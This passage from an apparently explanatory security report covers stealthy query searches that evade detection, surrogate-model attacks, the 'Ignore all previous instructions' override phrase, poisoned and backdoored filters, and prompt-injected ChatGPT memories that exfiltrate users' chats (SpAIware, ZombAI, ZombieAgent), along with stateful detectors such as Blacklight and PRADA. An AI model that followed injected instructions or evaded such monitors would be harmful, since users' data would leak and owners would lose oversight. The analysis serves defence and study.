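| Steps of 0.032, then 0.001 | 29 | 2 |
| Steps of 0.001 | 400 | 1 |

Halving is the attacker's best method if a block hurts them less than about six ordinary queries would. The two-step search is best if a block is equivalent to between about six and 370 queries, and taking 400 small steps is best above that. The score-based search in the earlier example triggers many blocks because it began with a forbidden input, and the filter blocked every query except the last.

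Debenedetti and colleagues replaced the halving in several attacks with these slower searches. For RayS on ImageNet, the single-block search cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.4 and multiplied unflagged ones by 3.4. A version that used two step sizes and stopped as soon as it found a clear improvement reduced both kinds of query. In other attacks, reducing flagged queries required a much larger increase in unflagged ones. OPT's flagged queries fell from 4,975 to 686, but its unflagged queries rose about 350-fold, to roughly 1.7 million for a single image.

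They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures from ImageNet. Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the stealthier version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Meta's published policy restricts an account for a day after seven violations. If the attacker switched accounts after every seven flagged queries, the ordinary attack would need 25 accounts and the stealthier one 12.

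That estimate is partly hypothetical, because the detector's maker sells it to companies that need to check such pictures, so it expects forbidden content and does not penalise anyone for sending it. Meta's penalty for seven violations lasts only a day, so a patient attacker might manage with fewer accounts. But the estimate ignores the possibility that a platform would notice a dozen accounts uploading versions of the same picture. Eykholt and colleagues consider even a few hundred flagged queries plenty to alert a defender.

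Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, argue that unflagged queries also use up an attacker's resources. Some stealthy attacks send around a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. On X, which allows an account 2,400 posts a day, they estimate that the attacker would need about ten accounts to absorb the flagged posts, if X suspends an account after ten violations, but about 400 to send the others. Their search takes both kinds of query into account. If a flagged query counts c times as much as an unflagged one, the search tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way across the interval, starting from the side where inputs pass. When c is 1, this is ordinary halving, and as c grows, it approaches the search in small steps. When c was 1,000, the weighted query total for halving was about 2.5 times that of their method.

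The owner of a system can influence this ratio. Permanent suspensions or checks on new accounts make flagged queries harder for an attacker to recover from, and daily limits make it harder to replace those queries with large numbers of harmless ones. Suspensions and account checks alone would still leave room for the stealthy attacks.

### On the live service, on a surrogate, or on a local copy

An attacker who runs the loop on the live service gets answers from the real target, including any filters around the model. The inputs don't have to transfer from a substitute model, and the attacker knows at once when one works. But the owner can log every query and may charge for it.

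Real services can also be harder to search than laboratory models. An ordinary image file has only 256 levels for each colour value, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the range, and many published attacks make changes smaller than that. Debenedetti and colleagues had to make RayS's steps coarser for the commercial detector, and they suspect that this is why the detector was much harder to evade than their own models. The changes that worked were noticeable, though they did not disguise what the pictures showed. Other studies had reported success rates above 95 percent with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that direct attacks on commercial cloud services were less effective than published results suggested.

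An attacker with a surrogate model can run most of the loop where the target's owner can't see it. In Kaspersky's test of its own malware detector, the researchers played an attacker who had collected harmless and malicious files. They uploaded the files' features, recorded the detector's verdicts, and trained a surrogate on them. They then ran a white-box attack on the surrogate and produced malware that got past the real detector.

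Searching on a surrogate raises no alarms, but an input that fools it may fail on the real model. Training the surrogate on the target's labels improves the match. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this requires examples from both sides of the decision boundary, so the attacker has to send some inputs that the target will flag. Those would be violations on a social network, but a malware scanner's customers are supposed to submit suspicious files, so a few thousand malicious ones may not look unusual. Services meant to examine bad inputs are therefore especially exposed to attackers who train surrogates this way.

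Sometimes the attacker can obtain the product itself. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the Chinese tax fraudsters who bypassed their phone's camera were attacking a facial recognition model inside an app on that phone. This was still a black-box attack because they could not look inside the model, but they could test one moving face after another. Eykholt and colleagues describe the method as closer to brute force than to a refined attack. A local copy gives the same answers as the product, which a surrogate may not, and it may not be monitored the way a live service is.

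Keeping a model on a server gives its owner a record of failed attempts that a copy on the customer's device may never send back. A limit on attempts inside the app would help, but an attacker who controls the phone may be able to remove the limit or reset it by reinstalling the app. The owner can more reliably check whether the picture came from the camera, although an attacker may modify the phone to defeat this check too.

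The three approaches can also be combined. An attacker might run the first few thousand turns of the loop on a surrogate and then use the live service to correct the result. Debenedetti and colleagues mention earlier work on such hybrids, which need fewer queries to the target than a search from scratch. The remaining live queries are probably the closest to success, so an owner who sees only these will see a short series of nearly successful attempts without the earlier ones that led to them.

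### What attackers do in practice

There is little evidence that criminals use these search algorithms. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms, and found no real incident that involved gradient calculations or adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector passed some 9,000 phishing pages to human experts because it could not classify them confidently. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. The 100 evasive pages that Vassilev and colleagues cite also came from this study. They relied on tricks that phishers had used for decades, such as cropping and blurring images.

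The paper's abstract refers to "abundant real-world evidence" that attackers use simple tactics. The conference slides are more cautious about whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)". The caution is justified, partly because the study drew its pages from cases where the detector was uncertain. An optimised attack that worked perfectly would make the detector confident that a page was legitimate, so the page would not be among those cases. The study shows that simple tricks are common in attacks that partly fooled the detector, but it can't show how common optimised attacks are among those that fooled it completely.

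Attackers who use simple tricks may still use feedback. Someone who blurs a logo, checks whether the page is still online the next day, and then tries cropping the logo is following the same cycle by hand. At the research seminar where the project began, industry participants summed this up as "Real attackers guess". A person who knows how phishing detectors work can guess well enough to need few queries. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, both relying only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the winners seem to have needed fewer queries because they took more time.

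An attacker's choice between guessing an input and computing one is largely economic. A phisher whose page stays up for a day has already succeeded, and would earn nothing more by using an algorithm to find a smaller change to the page's logo. Apruzzese and colleagues found that research rarely considers these economics. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of those 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

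Facebook's spam system places content models behind several other defences, and the early layers are meant to stop attacks that need many queries. Because the final verdict combines several layers, an attacker can't easily tell which layer reacted to which change. The verdict is also delayed, so each turn of the loop takes longer.

Newer evidence on phishing is consistent with the earlier findings, though it doesn't establish how attackers search. Ji (2024) and several co-authors tested six detectors on more than 450,000 real phishing sites. The detectors recognise fake pages by their resemblance to real brands, and they performed 20.7 percent worse than on the curated collections their developers had used. Phishers may have adapted to these detectors, but performance would also fall if the pages simply differed from those in the curated collections. The researchers then made more than 7,000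 altered pages using 14 kinds of visible change, which they didn't try to hide from human visitors. These changes particularly hurt detectors that depend on logos. A phisher who knows roughly how such a detector works can choose a change of this kind without querying it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, April 2023) reported that attacks on AI systems had so far mostly taken place in research settings. Experts at the workshop behind the report expected attacks to increase wherever defeating a model would bring clear financial gains or give a state a strategic advantage. The distillation campaigns of 2026 fit that prediction, although they involved extraction rather than evasion. There are still few public reports of evasion by optimised search. Defenders have good reason to deal with cropped logos first, but the lack of reports is weak evidence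 that optimised attacks are rare, because such attacks are designed to go unnoticed.

### Repeated attempts on language models

A language model rarely gives an attacker anything as convenient as a falling score, and a refusal may not show whether the last change helped. But the attacker can try again, and the same request may get a different answer because most services choose each word partly at random. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

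1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a one percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 percent. At 482 attempts, the number it took to empty Freysa's wallet, the chance is over 99 percent. A safeguard that stops 99 of every 100 attempts can therefore look strong in a test with one attempt per request and still fail against an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts in an afternoon.

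Real attempts are not independent. The formula overstates the risk if a model refuses a particular request however often someone repeats it, and understates the risk if the attacker learns from each reply and improves the next attempt. Adaptive testing in 2025 and 2026 has generally found that success rates rise with the number of permitted attempts. Defences that stopped a fixed list of known attacks often failed once testers could revise their inputs in response to the outputs.

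In 2024, Eykholt and colleagues described prompt injection and jailbreaking as the new form of evasion, and noted that attackers had already found ways around filters placed before and after the model. They compared safety training to adversarial training because both add attack examples with corrected answers to the training data. They worried that research on generative models would repeat the previous decade's pattern of testing the model in isolation and giving the attacker unlimited attempts.

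The owner of a deployed application can limit an attacker's attempts by restricting how often an account may retry a refused request. The owner can also require a person to approve each payment, whatever the model answers. Attackers could fail hundreds of times against Freysa and still succeed, because one wrong decision by the model was enough to release the money.

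## Persistence: when an attack needs a foothold and when it does not

Whether someone attacking a model needs a foothold depends on their goal and on how hard it is to reach the model a second time. Intruders in company networks usually want to return, which is why Lockheed Martin's kill chain has a separate stage for installation. Whoever emptied the Freysa agent's wallet had no reason to return, because the money had already moved and a backdoor would only have left more evidence.

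### What counts as persistence

Persistence is a change an attacker leaves in the victim's system that preserves the attacker's access or influence after the first interaction ends. MITRE's *Persistence* defines the term more narrowly for the ATT&CK catalogue, as techniques for keeping access to a system across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. The change need not be malware. MITRE lists creating an account on the victim's system as one technique, because an intruder with a valid login may not need a remote-control program.

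ATLAS repeats this wording, but its examples, poisoned training data and manipulated models, don't quite fit it. Poisoning a spam filter changes how it classifies email from then on but doesn't let the attacker log in to anything, so a definition of persistence for machine learning has to cover influence as well as access.

It is harder to say when a first interaction with a chatbot ends. A malicious sentence near the start of a conversation stays in the model's context for every later answer, and NVIDIA counts this as persistence. Brodt and colleagues require the instructions to survive "beyond a single inference", meaning one run of the model, but they also speak of a foothold across different sessions, which is a much stricter condition. The stricter one is more useful to a defender, because closing the conversation removes any instructions that don't meet it. Instructions can meet it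 in a conversation that people return to for weeks, or in a shared Slack thread, where MITRE notes that one person's message may affect what an agent later does for others. Brodt and colleagues list 17 persistent cases, but one of them, the Reprompt attack on Microsoft's Copilot, lasted only for a session.

An attacker had persistence if their advantage would disappear when the owner restored the whole system, including its stored data, to its state before the attacker arrived. This test distinguishes persistence from things that resemble it.

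A persistent attacker is someone who keeps trying, and restoring the system does not discourage them. The 481 failed attempts before Freysa paid out show persistence only in this everyday sense.

A weakness in the model also survives, because the restored system has the same weakness. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman et al., 2025) reports that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the developer's instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. The dates come from a meme encyclopedia and a news article, so the paper's claim that the phrase broke "any" such instructions is probably too strong. But nobody had planted the weakness, and it lasted through several generations of models.

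Restoring the system doesn't remove what the attacker has already learned from it. A surrogate model or a list of working inputs is stored on the attacker's own computer, where the victim can't find or delete it.

### The argument that nothing need stay behind

The case for attacks without persistence has four premises:

1. Intruders install something because access is hard to regain.
2. A public model gives access to anyone.
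3. The weakness remains as long as the model doesn't change.
4. What the attacker gains, such as a copy or a working input, stays with the attacker.

If all four are true, the attacker can leave nothing behind and lose nothing by it.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the cost of getting back in. Suppose an attacker wants to use a system n times. Each entry costs e, and a foothold costs f, including the risk that someone discovers it. Entering separately every time costs n × e, while entering once and installing a foothold costs e + f. The foothold is worth having when

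f < (n − 1) × e.

For the attackers who reached Target through its refrigeration contractor, e was at least two months of work, so even a foothold that took a lot of work to establish made sense. All the queries needed to copy the neural network discussed earlier cost about 54 dollars. A foothold inside the service would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that, which is hardly realistic.

The formula also separates two reasons for leaving no foothold. An intruder who finds entry expensive may still install nothing, and break in again later, to leave fewer traces. A customer of a public model loses nothing by going without a foothold, because it would cost more than it saved. A defender who searches the disks and finds no malicious file can't tell which reason applies. The reason may become clearer when the owner makes access harder, for instance by checking customers' identities, because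 that raises e and an attacker who never needed a foothold may begin to want one.

*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on systems that combine several models, groups the attacks under headings from ATT&CK but has no heading for persistence. This is only weak evidence that attackers don't need persistence, because the survey's chart still includes, at an earlier stage, poisoned training data and malicious database entries, both of which can last for months.

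### Where access is not open

Regaining access is only one reason attackers install malware. Kaspersky's *Persistence* lists others, including long-term spying, theft, and selling access to other criminals. Attackers who want to observe or influence events as they happen need something in place at the time. For example, the malware on Target's cash registers had to be there when customers paid, and even unrestricted access to the registers at night would have been of little use.

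Many models, such as the hospital's detector of improper record access, are also not public. An outsider would have to break in first, and would then have the same reasons to stay as any other intruder. Banerjee and colleagues divide attackers by level of access, from remote users of an interface, to people with administrator rights, to people who can handle the hardware. The argument that access is open applies only to the remote users.

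Anyone can open a ChatGPT account, but that account doesn't let them read or change another user's conversations. According to NVIDIA, text that attackers type in themselves usually affects only their own session. To reach another user, an attacker has to put text somewhere that user's assistant will read it, and then wait. The attacker can't repeat this at will, so e is high even though the model is open to everyone. Brodt and colleagues point out that an attacker without persistence has to inject the instructions again for every interaction.

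Persistence hardly matters in extraction, because the attacker is a customer of the model being extracted. It matters in attacks on assistants because the attacker usually wants something from another customer.

Brodt and colleagues exaggerate in their Lawfare article when they call an attack that disappears after one interaction "a nuisance" and write that a persistent one compromises the application "for good". More than half of their own cases had no persistence, including the theft from Freysa. Owners can also remove persistent instructions if they know where to look.

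Providers can also close accounts, which adds the cost of a new account to e. This rarely makes a foothold worthwhile as long as new accounts are cheap.

### What a model update destroys

An update can spoil what the attacker has learned, but not all of it equally. The two-feature filter, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.6, blocks any input scoring 0.5 or more. Suppose the attacker has a perfect copy of the filter and two inputs that pass, and the owner then retrains the filter, which raises its constant to 0.7.

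| What the attacker has | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.6006), found by halving | Passes, with a score just under 0.5 | Blocked, with a score of 0.525 |
| (0, 1), well past the boundary | Passes, with a score of 0.401 | Passes, with a score of 0.426 |
| The copy | Agrees with the filter on every input | Agrees on about 98 percent of inputs between 0 and 1 |

Inputs nearest the decision boundary fail first, so an attacker who wants to reuse an input for months would do better to move it well past the boundary, as they would when working from an imperfect copy of the model.

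The copy loses little accuracy, because it is wrong only in a narrow strip between the old boundary and the new one. An attacker who knows about the update can avoid that strip or correct the copy with a few new queries. The example suggests that the frequent retuning Nguyen warns about matters little unless the updates are large or the attacker needs great precision. But a real retraining can change every weight, so the loss of accuracy could be much greater than two percent.

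After an update blocks a particular input, the filter still has a decision boundary, and an attacker with an account can search for a new way across it. Brodt and colleagues see the same pattern in language models, where any one jailbreak works less well as the developer updates the model and its filters, but jailbreaking remains possible.

Williams-King and colleagues give an example of how narrow a repair can be. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to answer a question about breaking into a car when they asked it in English or in Japanese. When they asked in Japanese for an answer in English, it replied with a list of tools. They suggest that the safety training had covered each language separately but not requests that combined them.

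Attackers are least likely to lose what they gain from extraction. A company that has trained its own model on Claude's answers keeps whatever that model learned, even if Anthropic withdraws the version that gave the answers. The company's model may fall behind newer ones, which would explain why MiniMax redirected its queries so quickly when Anthropic released a new model. Falling behind gives the company a reason to query again, but not to leave anything in Anthropic's systems.

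### Five hard cases

Restoring the victim's system settles some cases more easily than others.

| Case | Where the lasting thing is | Would restoring the victim's system remove it? | Persistence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sticker that makes cars misread a road sign | On the street | No | No, unless the carmaker trains on pictures of it |
| An input that gets past a filter again and again | On the attacker's computer | No | No |
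| A stolen copy of a model | On the attacker's computer | No | No |
| A pool of replacement accounts | In the provider's customer records | Yes, but the attacker could sign up again | Only when sign-up is no longer open |
| An instruction saved in an assistant's memory | In the victim's account | Yes | Yes |

NVIDIA includes stickers among the malicious inputs that can mislead models in physical settings such as self-driving cars. A sticker on a stop sign could affect every passing car for months, but once a car has driven on, nothing in it has changed and its software contains nothing to remove. The sign resembles a public web page with hidden instructions, which Brodt and colleagues count only as a way into the system. An invitation in the victim's own calendar is different because the calendar is part of the system under attack.

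Whether the sticker counts as persistent depends on the victim. For the road authority, which owns the sign, the sticker is a lasting change to its property, and cleaning the sign fixes it. If the carmaker collects pictures from its cars and trains the next model on them, the sticker may also affect that model, and the attack would then persist in the carmaker's own system.

An evading input gives the attacker no foothold, because the attacker has to deliver it each time, and each delivery gives the owner another chance to block it. A stolen copy of a model may outlast any backdoor, since the model's owner can't delete it. But the thief no longer has any hold on the original, and an investigator won't find the copy by searching the victim's network.

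Replacement accounts are the hardest case. They exist in the provider's records and preserve the attacker's access when the provider closes other accounts, so they seem to fit the definition of persistence word for word. In ATT&CK, MITRE classifies creating an account as persistence if an intruder with enough access to the victim's system creates it there. In ATLAS, MITRE also lists accounts under Resource Development, among the things an attacker prepares or buys in advance.

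The better distinction is whether the account preserves access the attacker would otherwise lose. While anyone can sign up, a spare account saves only a few minutes and perhaps a small fee. If the provider then bans a company or begins to check identities, accounts the company opened earlier become much more valuable, because it can't openly replace them. They then serve the same purpose as a hidden login on a victim's server. The thousands of false accounts in the distillation campaigns probably fall between these two situations, because the accused laboratories were getting around a ban but evidently could still obtain new accounts.

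### Poisoned data and backdoored models

Poisoning leaves a change in the model itself. In the mail filter described in the background, each suspicious word adds 0.8, the constant is −2, and a stranger's message with three suspicious words scores 0.60, so the filter blocks it. Suppose an attacker sends many such messages that look harmless, and the analysts decide the filter is too strict and lower the constant to −2.5. A stranger's message with three suspicious words now scores 0.475 and passes.

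Next the attacker does the same with four-word messages, which score 0.67 after the first adjustment. If the analysts lower the constant again, to −3.3, these also score 0.475. A message that scored 0.77 at the beginning now gets through, though the attacker has not broken into any system. Nguyen, who proposed this method but did not test it, compares it to boiling a frog slowly.

The attacker doesn't have to maintain the change. It lasts until someone notices it, and every other spammer benefits from it too. The owner can restore the old constant, but if the attacker's messages are still in the training collection with the label "legitimate", the next retraining could produce the same error, so the owner has to clean the data too.

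A backdoor in a model is harder to notice, because it does nothing until an input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the mail filter has a third feature, which is 1 if a message contains a certain odd phrase and 0 if it doesn't, with a weight of −5. A stranger's message with four suspicious words still scores 0.77. With the phrase added, it scores σ(−3.8), or about 0.02, and passes. Ordinary mail never contains the phrase, so the backdoor doesn't change its scores, and a test of the filter's accuracy would not reveal it.

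An attacker can create such a weight by adding training messages labeled "legitimate" that contain both the phrase and many suspicious words. An attacker can also publish a ready-made model containing the backdoor and wait for companies to download it. In a neural network, the effect of the trigger may involve thousands of parameters, none of which looks suspicious by itself. If the model arrived with the backdoor, the company has no clean backup to restore.

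Williams-King and colleagues describe this kind of poisoning as a way to make future re-entry possible. "Re-entry" is a little misleading, because the attacker gets control of one answer, not a login, and still has to deliver an input that contains the trigger. A backdoor in a mail filter is easy to use because anyone can send an email, but one in the hospital's detector would be useful only to someone whose actions appear in the access logs.

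### Text that stays in memory and retrieval stores

An attacker can make a persistent change to an application built on a language model by adding a single sentence. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of persistence by what brings that sentence back into the model's context.

In retrieval-dependent persistence, the attacker's text sits in a document, email or calendar entry until the application fetches it. The attack works only if someone asks about a related subject. If two percent of a company's questions lead the application to the planted document, the chance that at least one of 100 independent questions does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Employees at a busy company could ask that many questions in less than a day.

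Retrieval-independent persistence means that the text enters the model's context whatever the user asks. Many assistants save facts that users want them to remember, such as a dietary restriction or a preferred language. The application adds these saved notes to later conversations, so a malicious note also enters them. Six of the 17 persistent cases in the promptware paper have this form.

Brodt and colleagues say that retrieval-independent persistence guarantees reactivation, but it guarantees at most that the model reads the text again. The model may not follow the instruction in every conversation, and the application may not load every note every time. NVIDIA recommends that applications retrieve memories only when they are relevant to the current request. That would make rereading probable rather than guaranteed, but it would also make the assistant less attentive.

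Agents offer more places for an attacker's change to survive. MITRE's ATLAS entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers both memories and conversation threads, and notes that an attacker may only have to prompt the model to add something to its memory. An attacker can also edit an agent's configuration file, which affects every other agent that uses the same file. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes altering a tool the agent already trusts, perhaps by changing its description or sending its output somewhere else. Clearing the agent's memory does not undo this change, because it is in the tool.

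### SpAIware, from a web page to a repair

The best-documented example of a planted memory is SpAIware, which Johann Rehberger demonstrated against ChatGPT in 2024. It combined a weakness that let outside text write to ChatGPT's memory with another that let ChatGPT's answers carry data to an outside server.

The second weakness was older. According to Johann Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024), OpenAI received a report in April 2023 that attackers could steal data through images. To display an image, an app requests it from a web address. If malicious instructions make the model put the user's words into that address, the request sends those words to whoever runs the server. In December 2023 OpenAI introduced a check on such addresses, but only in the web version of ChatGPT, so other versions, including the one for iPhones, remained vulnerable.

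OpenAI began to introduce ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024. Within three months, according to a press report quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*, Rehberger had found that emails, blog posts and documents could create permanent memories. He made ChatGPT believe that a user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and thought the Earth was flat. He reported this in May, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security one.

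In June he sent a demonstration of the complete attack. The victim had ChatGPT open a web page that contained hidden instructions, which ChatGPT followed by saving a new memory. When the victim later started an unrelated conversation, the memory returned to the model's context with instructions to send out the victim's messages and ChatGPT's replies. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024), which describes the attack on the macOS app, quotes Rehberger's warning that it would continue into "any future chat sessions". The attacker didn't need the victim's password or another visit to the web page.

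OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024, about four months after the first report on memory and 17 months after the report on images. The fix stopped the attack from sending data out, but the security company Anvilogic reported that injected prompts could still manipulate stored memories. Updating the app also may not delete a memory that is already there. Rehberger advised users to install the latest version and review their memories regularly.

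This was a sensible place to break the chain, because a false memory that can't send data out is far less dangerous than one that can, and blocking one route out is easier than teaching a model which text to trust. But a false memory can still do harm without sending data out, such as by steering the user toward a particular product. The fix also works only until someone finds another route. In October 2024, a month after the fix, a demonstration called ZombAI planted a memory that told ChatGPT to keep fetching new instructions from a page on GitHub, as Brodt and colleagues recount. An attacker could then change the instructions without altering the memory again.

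In January 2026, *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware on its own research, described another attack that used ChatGPT's memory to steal data. When the victim shared a file containing hidden instructions, ChatGPT saved them to its memory. From then on, it carried out the attacker's task before answering any question. Radware says it got data out through OpenAI's own servers and through images, the route first reported in 2023. OpenAI's earlier fixes had evidently covered only certain versions or methods, though Radware sells security products and has an interest in making its findings sound alarming.

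These were all demonstrations by researchers. The evidence from outside the laboratory concerns advertising more than spying. In February 2026, according to a summary on the website Automation Switch, Microsoft reported finding 50 distinct prompts over 60 days that were intended to influence assistants' memories for promotional purposes. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. One method was a link that opened an assistant with the prompt already filled in. Microsoft counted attempts, so the figures don't show how many assistants saved the message or recommended anything because of it. Advertisers need persistence because the message has to stay in memory until the user asks for a recommendation.

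### Which deployments give an attacker a foothold

A stateless classifier keeps nothing from one query to the next. If its owner has also frozen the parameters, an outsider cannot change the model by querying it, however many queries they send. Evasion and extraction against such a classifier fit the argument for attacks without persistence almost perfectly. But "stateless" describes only the running model. If the owner saves queries and later trains on them, an attacker's inputs can persist in the training data, and the classifier is open to the slow poisoning that Nguyen describes.

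A chatbot without memory is in much the same position, apart from long or shared conversations. Adding memory changes this more for the user than for the provider. An attacker who wants to copy the model or get a forbidden answer still needs no foothold, but one who wants another user's data can now leave instructions in the memory, which is easy to overlook. MITRE notes that chat windows often don't show a prompt injected into an ongoing conversation, and that an attacker with access to the account can edit the history to hide the changes. The obvious countermeasure, which NVIDIA recommends, is to let users read and delete stored memories, though this works only if they check them.

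Whether an attacker needs a foothold in an agent with tools depends on the attacker's goal. A single successful prompt is enough to get one payment. To follow a company's work for months, the attacker could establish a foothold in the agent's memory, configuration, tools or document store, and the agent may be able to write to each of these on the attacker's behalf. NVIDIA therefore advises owners to require human approval, or at least stricter cleaning, before an agent writes anything that other users or agents will read.

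An agent that can run code also gives attackers a way to use the older kind of persistence. Brodt and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run code through the agent can begin a conventional intrusion and install an ordinary backdoor on a computer. Security teams know how to look for such backdoors, and they can compare a changed configuration file with last week's version. A false memory is harder to spot because it is stored among other sentences, and its wording may differ from one victim to the next.

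## Detecting probing from the history of queries

An attacker who searches for a working input on a live service may leave no trace in the model, but the owner can record every query. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed using that record to detect the search while it is under way. Stateful detection evaluates each query by its relation to earlier ones. Previous detectors examined each input by itself, and researchers had struggled to make them work.

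A series of queries can look suspicious even when no single query does. In the halving search on the two-feature filter, an ordinary user might have sent any one of the ten inputs, but each gap between consecutive inputs is half the one before. The first gap is 0.25, and the last is only 0.001. Two inputs picked at random, with both features between 0 and 1, would be about 0.52 apart on average.

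An attacker who alters a photograph leaves a similar trail, because the final picture has to resemble the original. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compared pictures from three attacks with ordinary photographs from ImageNet. Consecutive attack pictures were 20 to 380 times closer to each other than random pairs of ordinary photographs.

### Fingerprints and matches

Comparing whole pictures would be too slow for a busy service. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million earlier ones. Stateful detectors therefore turn each query into a compact fingerprint, compare it with the stored fingerprints of earlier queries, and raise an alert if the match is too close.

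Chen and colleagues used a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each picture into 256 numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers to a picture and a rotated or brightened copy, and very different numbers to unrelated pictures. For a new query x, the detector finds the 50 most similar stored queries from the same account, x₁ to x₅₀, and calculates their average distance from x:

d(x) = (1/50) × (‖E(x) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(x₅₀)‖),

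where E is the encoder. It raises an alert if d(x) falls below a threshold, which the researchers set so that 0.1 percent of ordinary training pictures would trigger it. After an alert, the detector clears the account's history and the owner closes the account.

The researchers tested the detector on CIFAR-10 against two attacks that used only the model's output labels. Both attacks always succeeded eventually. On average, one set off 288 alerts over about 14,700 queries and the other 6,377 alerts over about 325,200, or roughly one alert every 51 queries. The detector can't react faster because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes the same limit. It applies the detector to a different abuse, in which an outsider makes a model perform a task its owner never intended.

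Blacklight, which appeared at a security conference in 2022, needs no trained encoder. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it works as follows:

1. It rounds each of the 3,072 colour values to a coarse step of 50, so that most small changes disappear. Values of 120 and 128, for example, both end up in the step from 100 to 150.
2. It moves a window of 20 values along the picture, one value at a time. This gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
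3. It calculates a hash of each window together with a secret random number, and keeps the 50 largest hashes as the fingerprint.
4. It flags the query if more than 25 of these hashes also appear in any one stored fingerprint, whichever account sent the earlier query.

Changing a single colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so the fingerprint stays almost the same. If D windows differ between two pictures, their fingerprints share about

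50 × (1 − D/3,053)

hashes. Two pictures that differ in a tenth of their windows share about 45, while two that differ in nine tenths share about five. The secret number makes it hard for an attacker to predict which windows will end up in the fingerprint.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image tasks. It detected every attack before the attack succeeded, usually within two to seven queries, though one attack took up to 48 queries to detect. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged fewer than two percent of the same attacks' queries, so the attacks succeeded 78 to 100 percent of the time.

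That comparison assumes that an attacker can switch to another account at no cost when the system's owner closes one. Chen and colleagues assume that accounts cost something and measure success by how many the attacker uses up. Their detector is therefore weak where accounts are free and much stronger where each one requires a valid credit card.

### Unusual distances in model extraction

Someone copying a model has no single picture to disguise, so a search for near-copies may find nothing. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) instead measures the distance from each query to the nearest of the client's earlier queries in the same class. For ordinary queries, these distances tend to follow a bell curve. But many extraction attacks start with a few real pictures and generate the rest by altering them in steps of a fixed size, which produces a spike at certain distances.

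Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a value W between 0 and 1 that is low if the distances are far from a bell curve. With a threshold of 0.96 on a digit classifier, PRADA caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, soon after they switched from real pictures to altered ones. It took 5,560 queries to catch a 2016 attack by Tramèr and colleagues that began with thousands of random inputs. None of the simulated ordinary customers set off an alert.

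Attacks on the road-sign model were harder to detect. At a threshold of 0.87, PRADA missed one attack altogether. At 0.94 it caught that attack but also raised many false alarms when Juuti and colleagues simulated a car repeatedly photographing the same sign as it approaches. The right threshold depends on how customers use the model, which the owner may not know in advance.

The method also depends on attackers generating their own inputs. *D-ADD* (2025), which presents a newer defence against model theft, shows that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting attacks such as KnockoffNets, which send existing pictures from another collection, so the distances between queries look much like an ordinary customer's. Requests relayed from real customers, as Anthropic alleges in the distillation campaigns, would probably cause the same problem. Distorting the model's scores wouldn't make up for this, since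 *D-ADD* finds that distortion gives almost no protection against a thief who uses only the top label.

### Three detectors with a memory of 50 queries

Eykholt and colleagues tested whether detection would stop the two evasion attacks that had always succeeded against their undefended classifiers. To succeed now, an attack had to fool the model without setting off an alert. The researchers tried three detectors, each of which stored the last 50 queries, and ran 100 trials per setting. The first detector flagged pictures whose colour values all lay within 8/255 of an earlier picture's. The second used a locality-sensitive hash, a short code that similar pictures tend to share, and the third was Blacklight.

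| Attacks stopped, out of 100 | Ordinary model, white-box | Ordinary model, black-box | Adversarially trained model, white-box | Adversarially trained model, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference | 65 | 66 | 94 | 76 |
| Locality-sensitive hash | 51 | 83 | 87 | 92 |
| Blacklight | 59 | 76 | 93 | 87 |

On the adversarially trained model, Blacklight usually caught the white-box attack in its second round, after about six queries, and the black-box attack after about 22. Most of the white-box attacks it missed had succeeded in their first round, so the attacker had no reason to send a second altered picture and Blacklight had nothing to match. Adversarial training makes these early successes rarer, so more attackers have to send another near-copy. Li and colleagues had seen a similar limit when they simulated an attacker with perfect knowledge of the gradient. One version of that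 attack needed only three queries on average, and Blacklight caught 81 percent of those attempts.

The black-box columns are the better guide for a public service, because an attacker with white-box knowledge would normally search on a private copy, where the owner has no detector. The pixel-difference detector also had an unrealistic advantage, because its threshold was the same as the limit on the attacker's changes. But the experiment may underrate detection in other respects. The detectors checked only the picture produced at the end of each round, whereas a live service would receive every query, and a round could include several.

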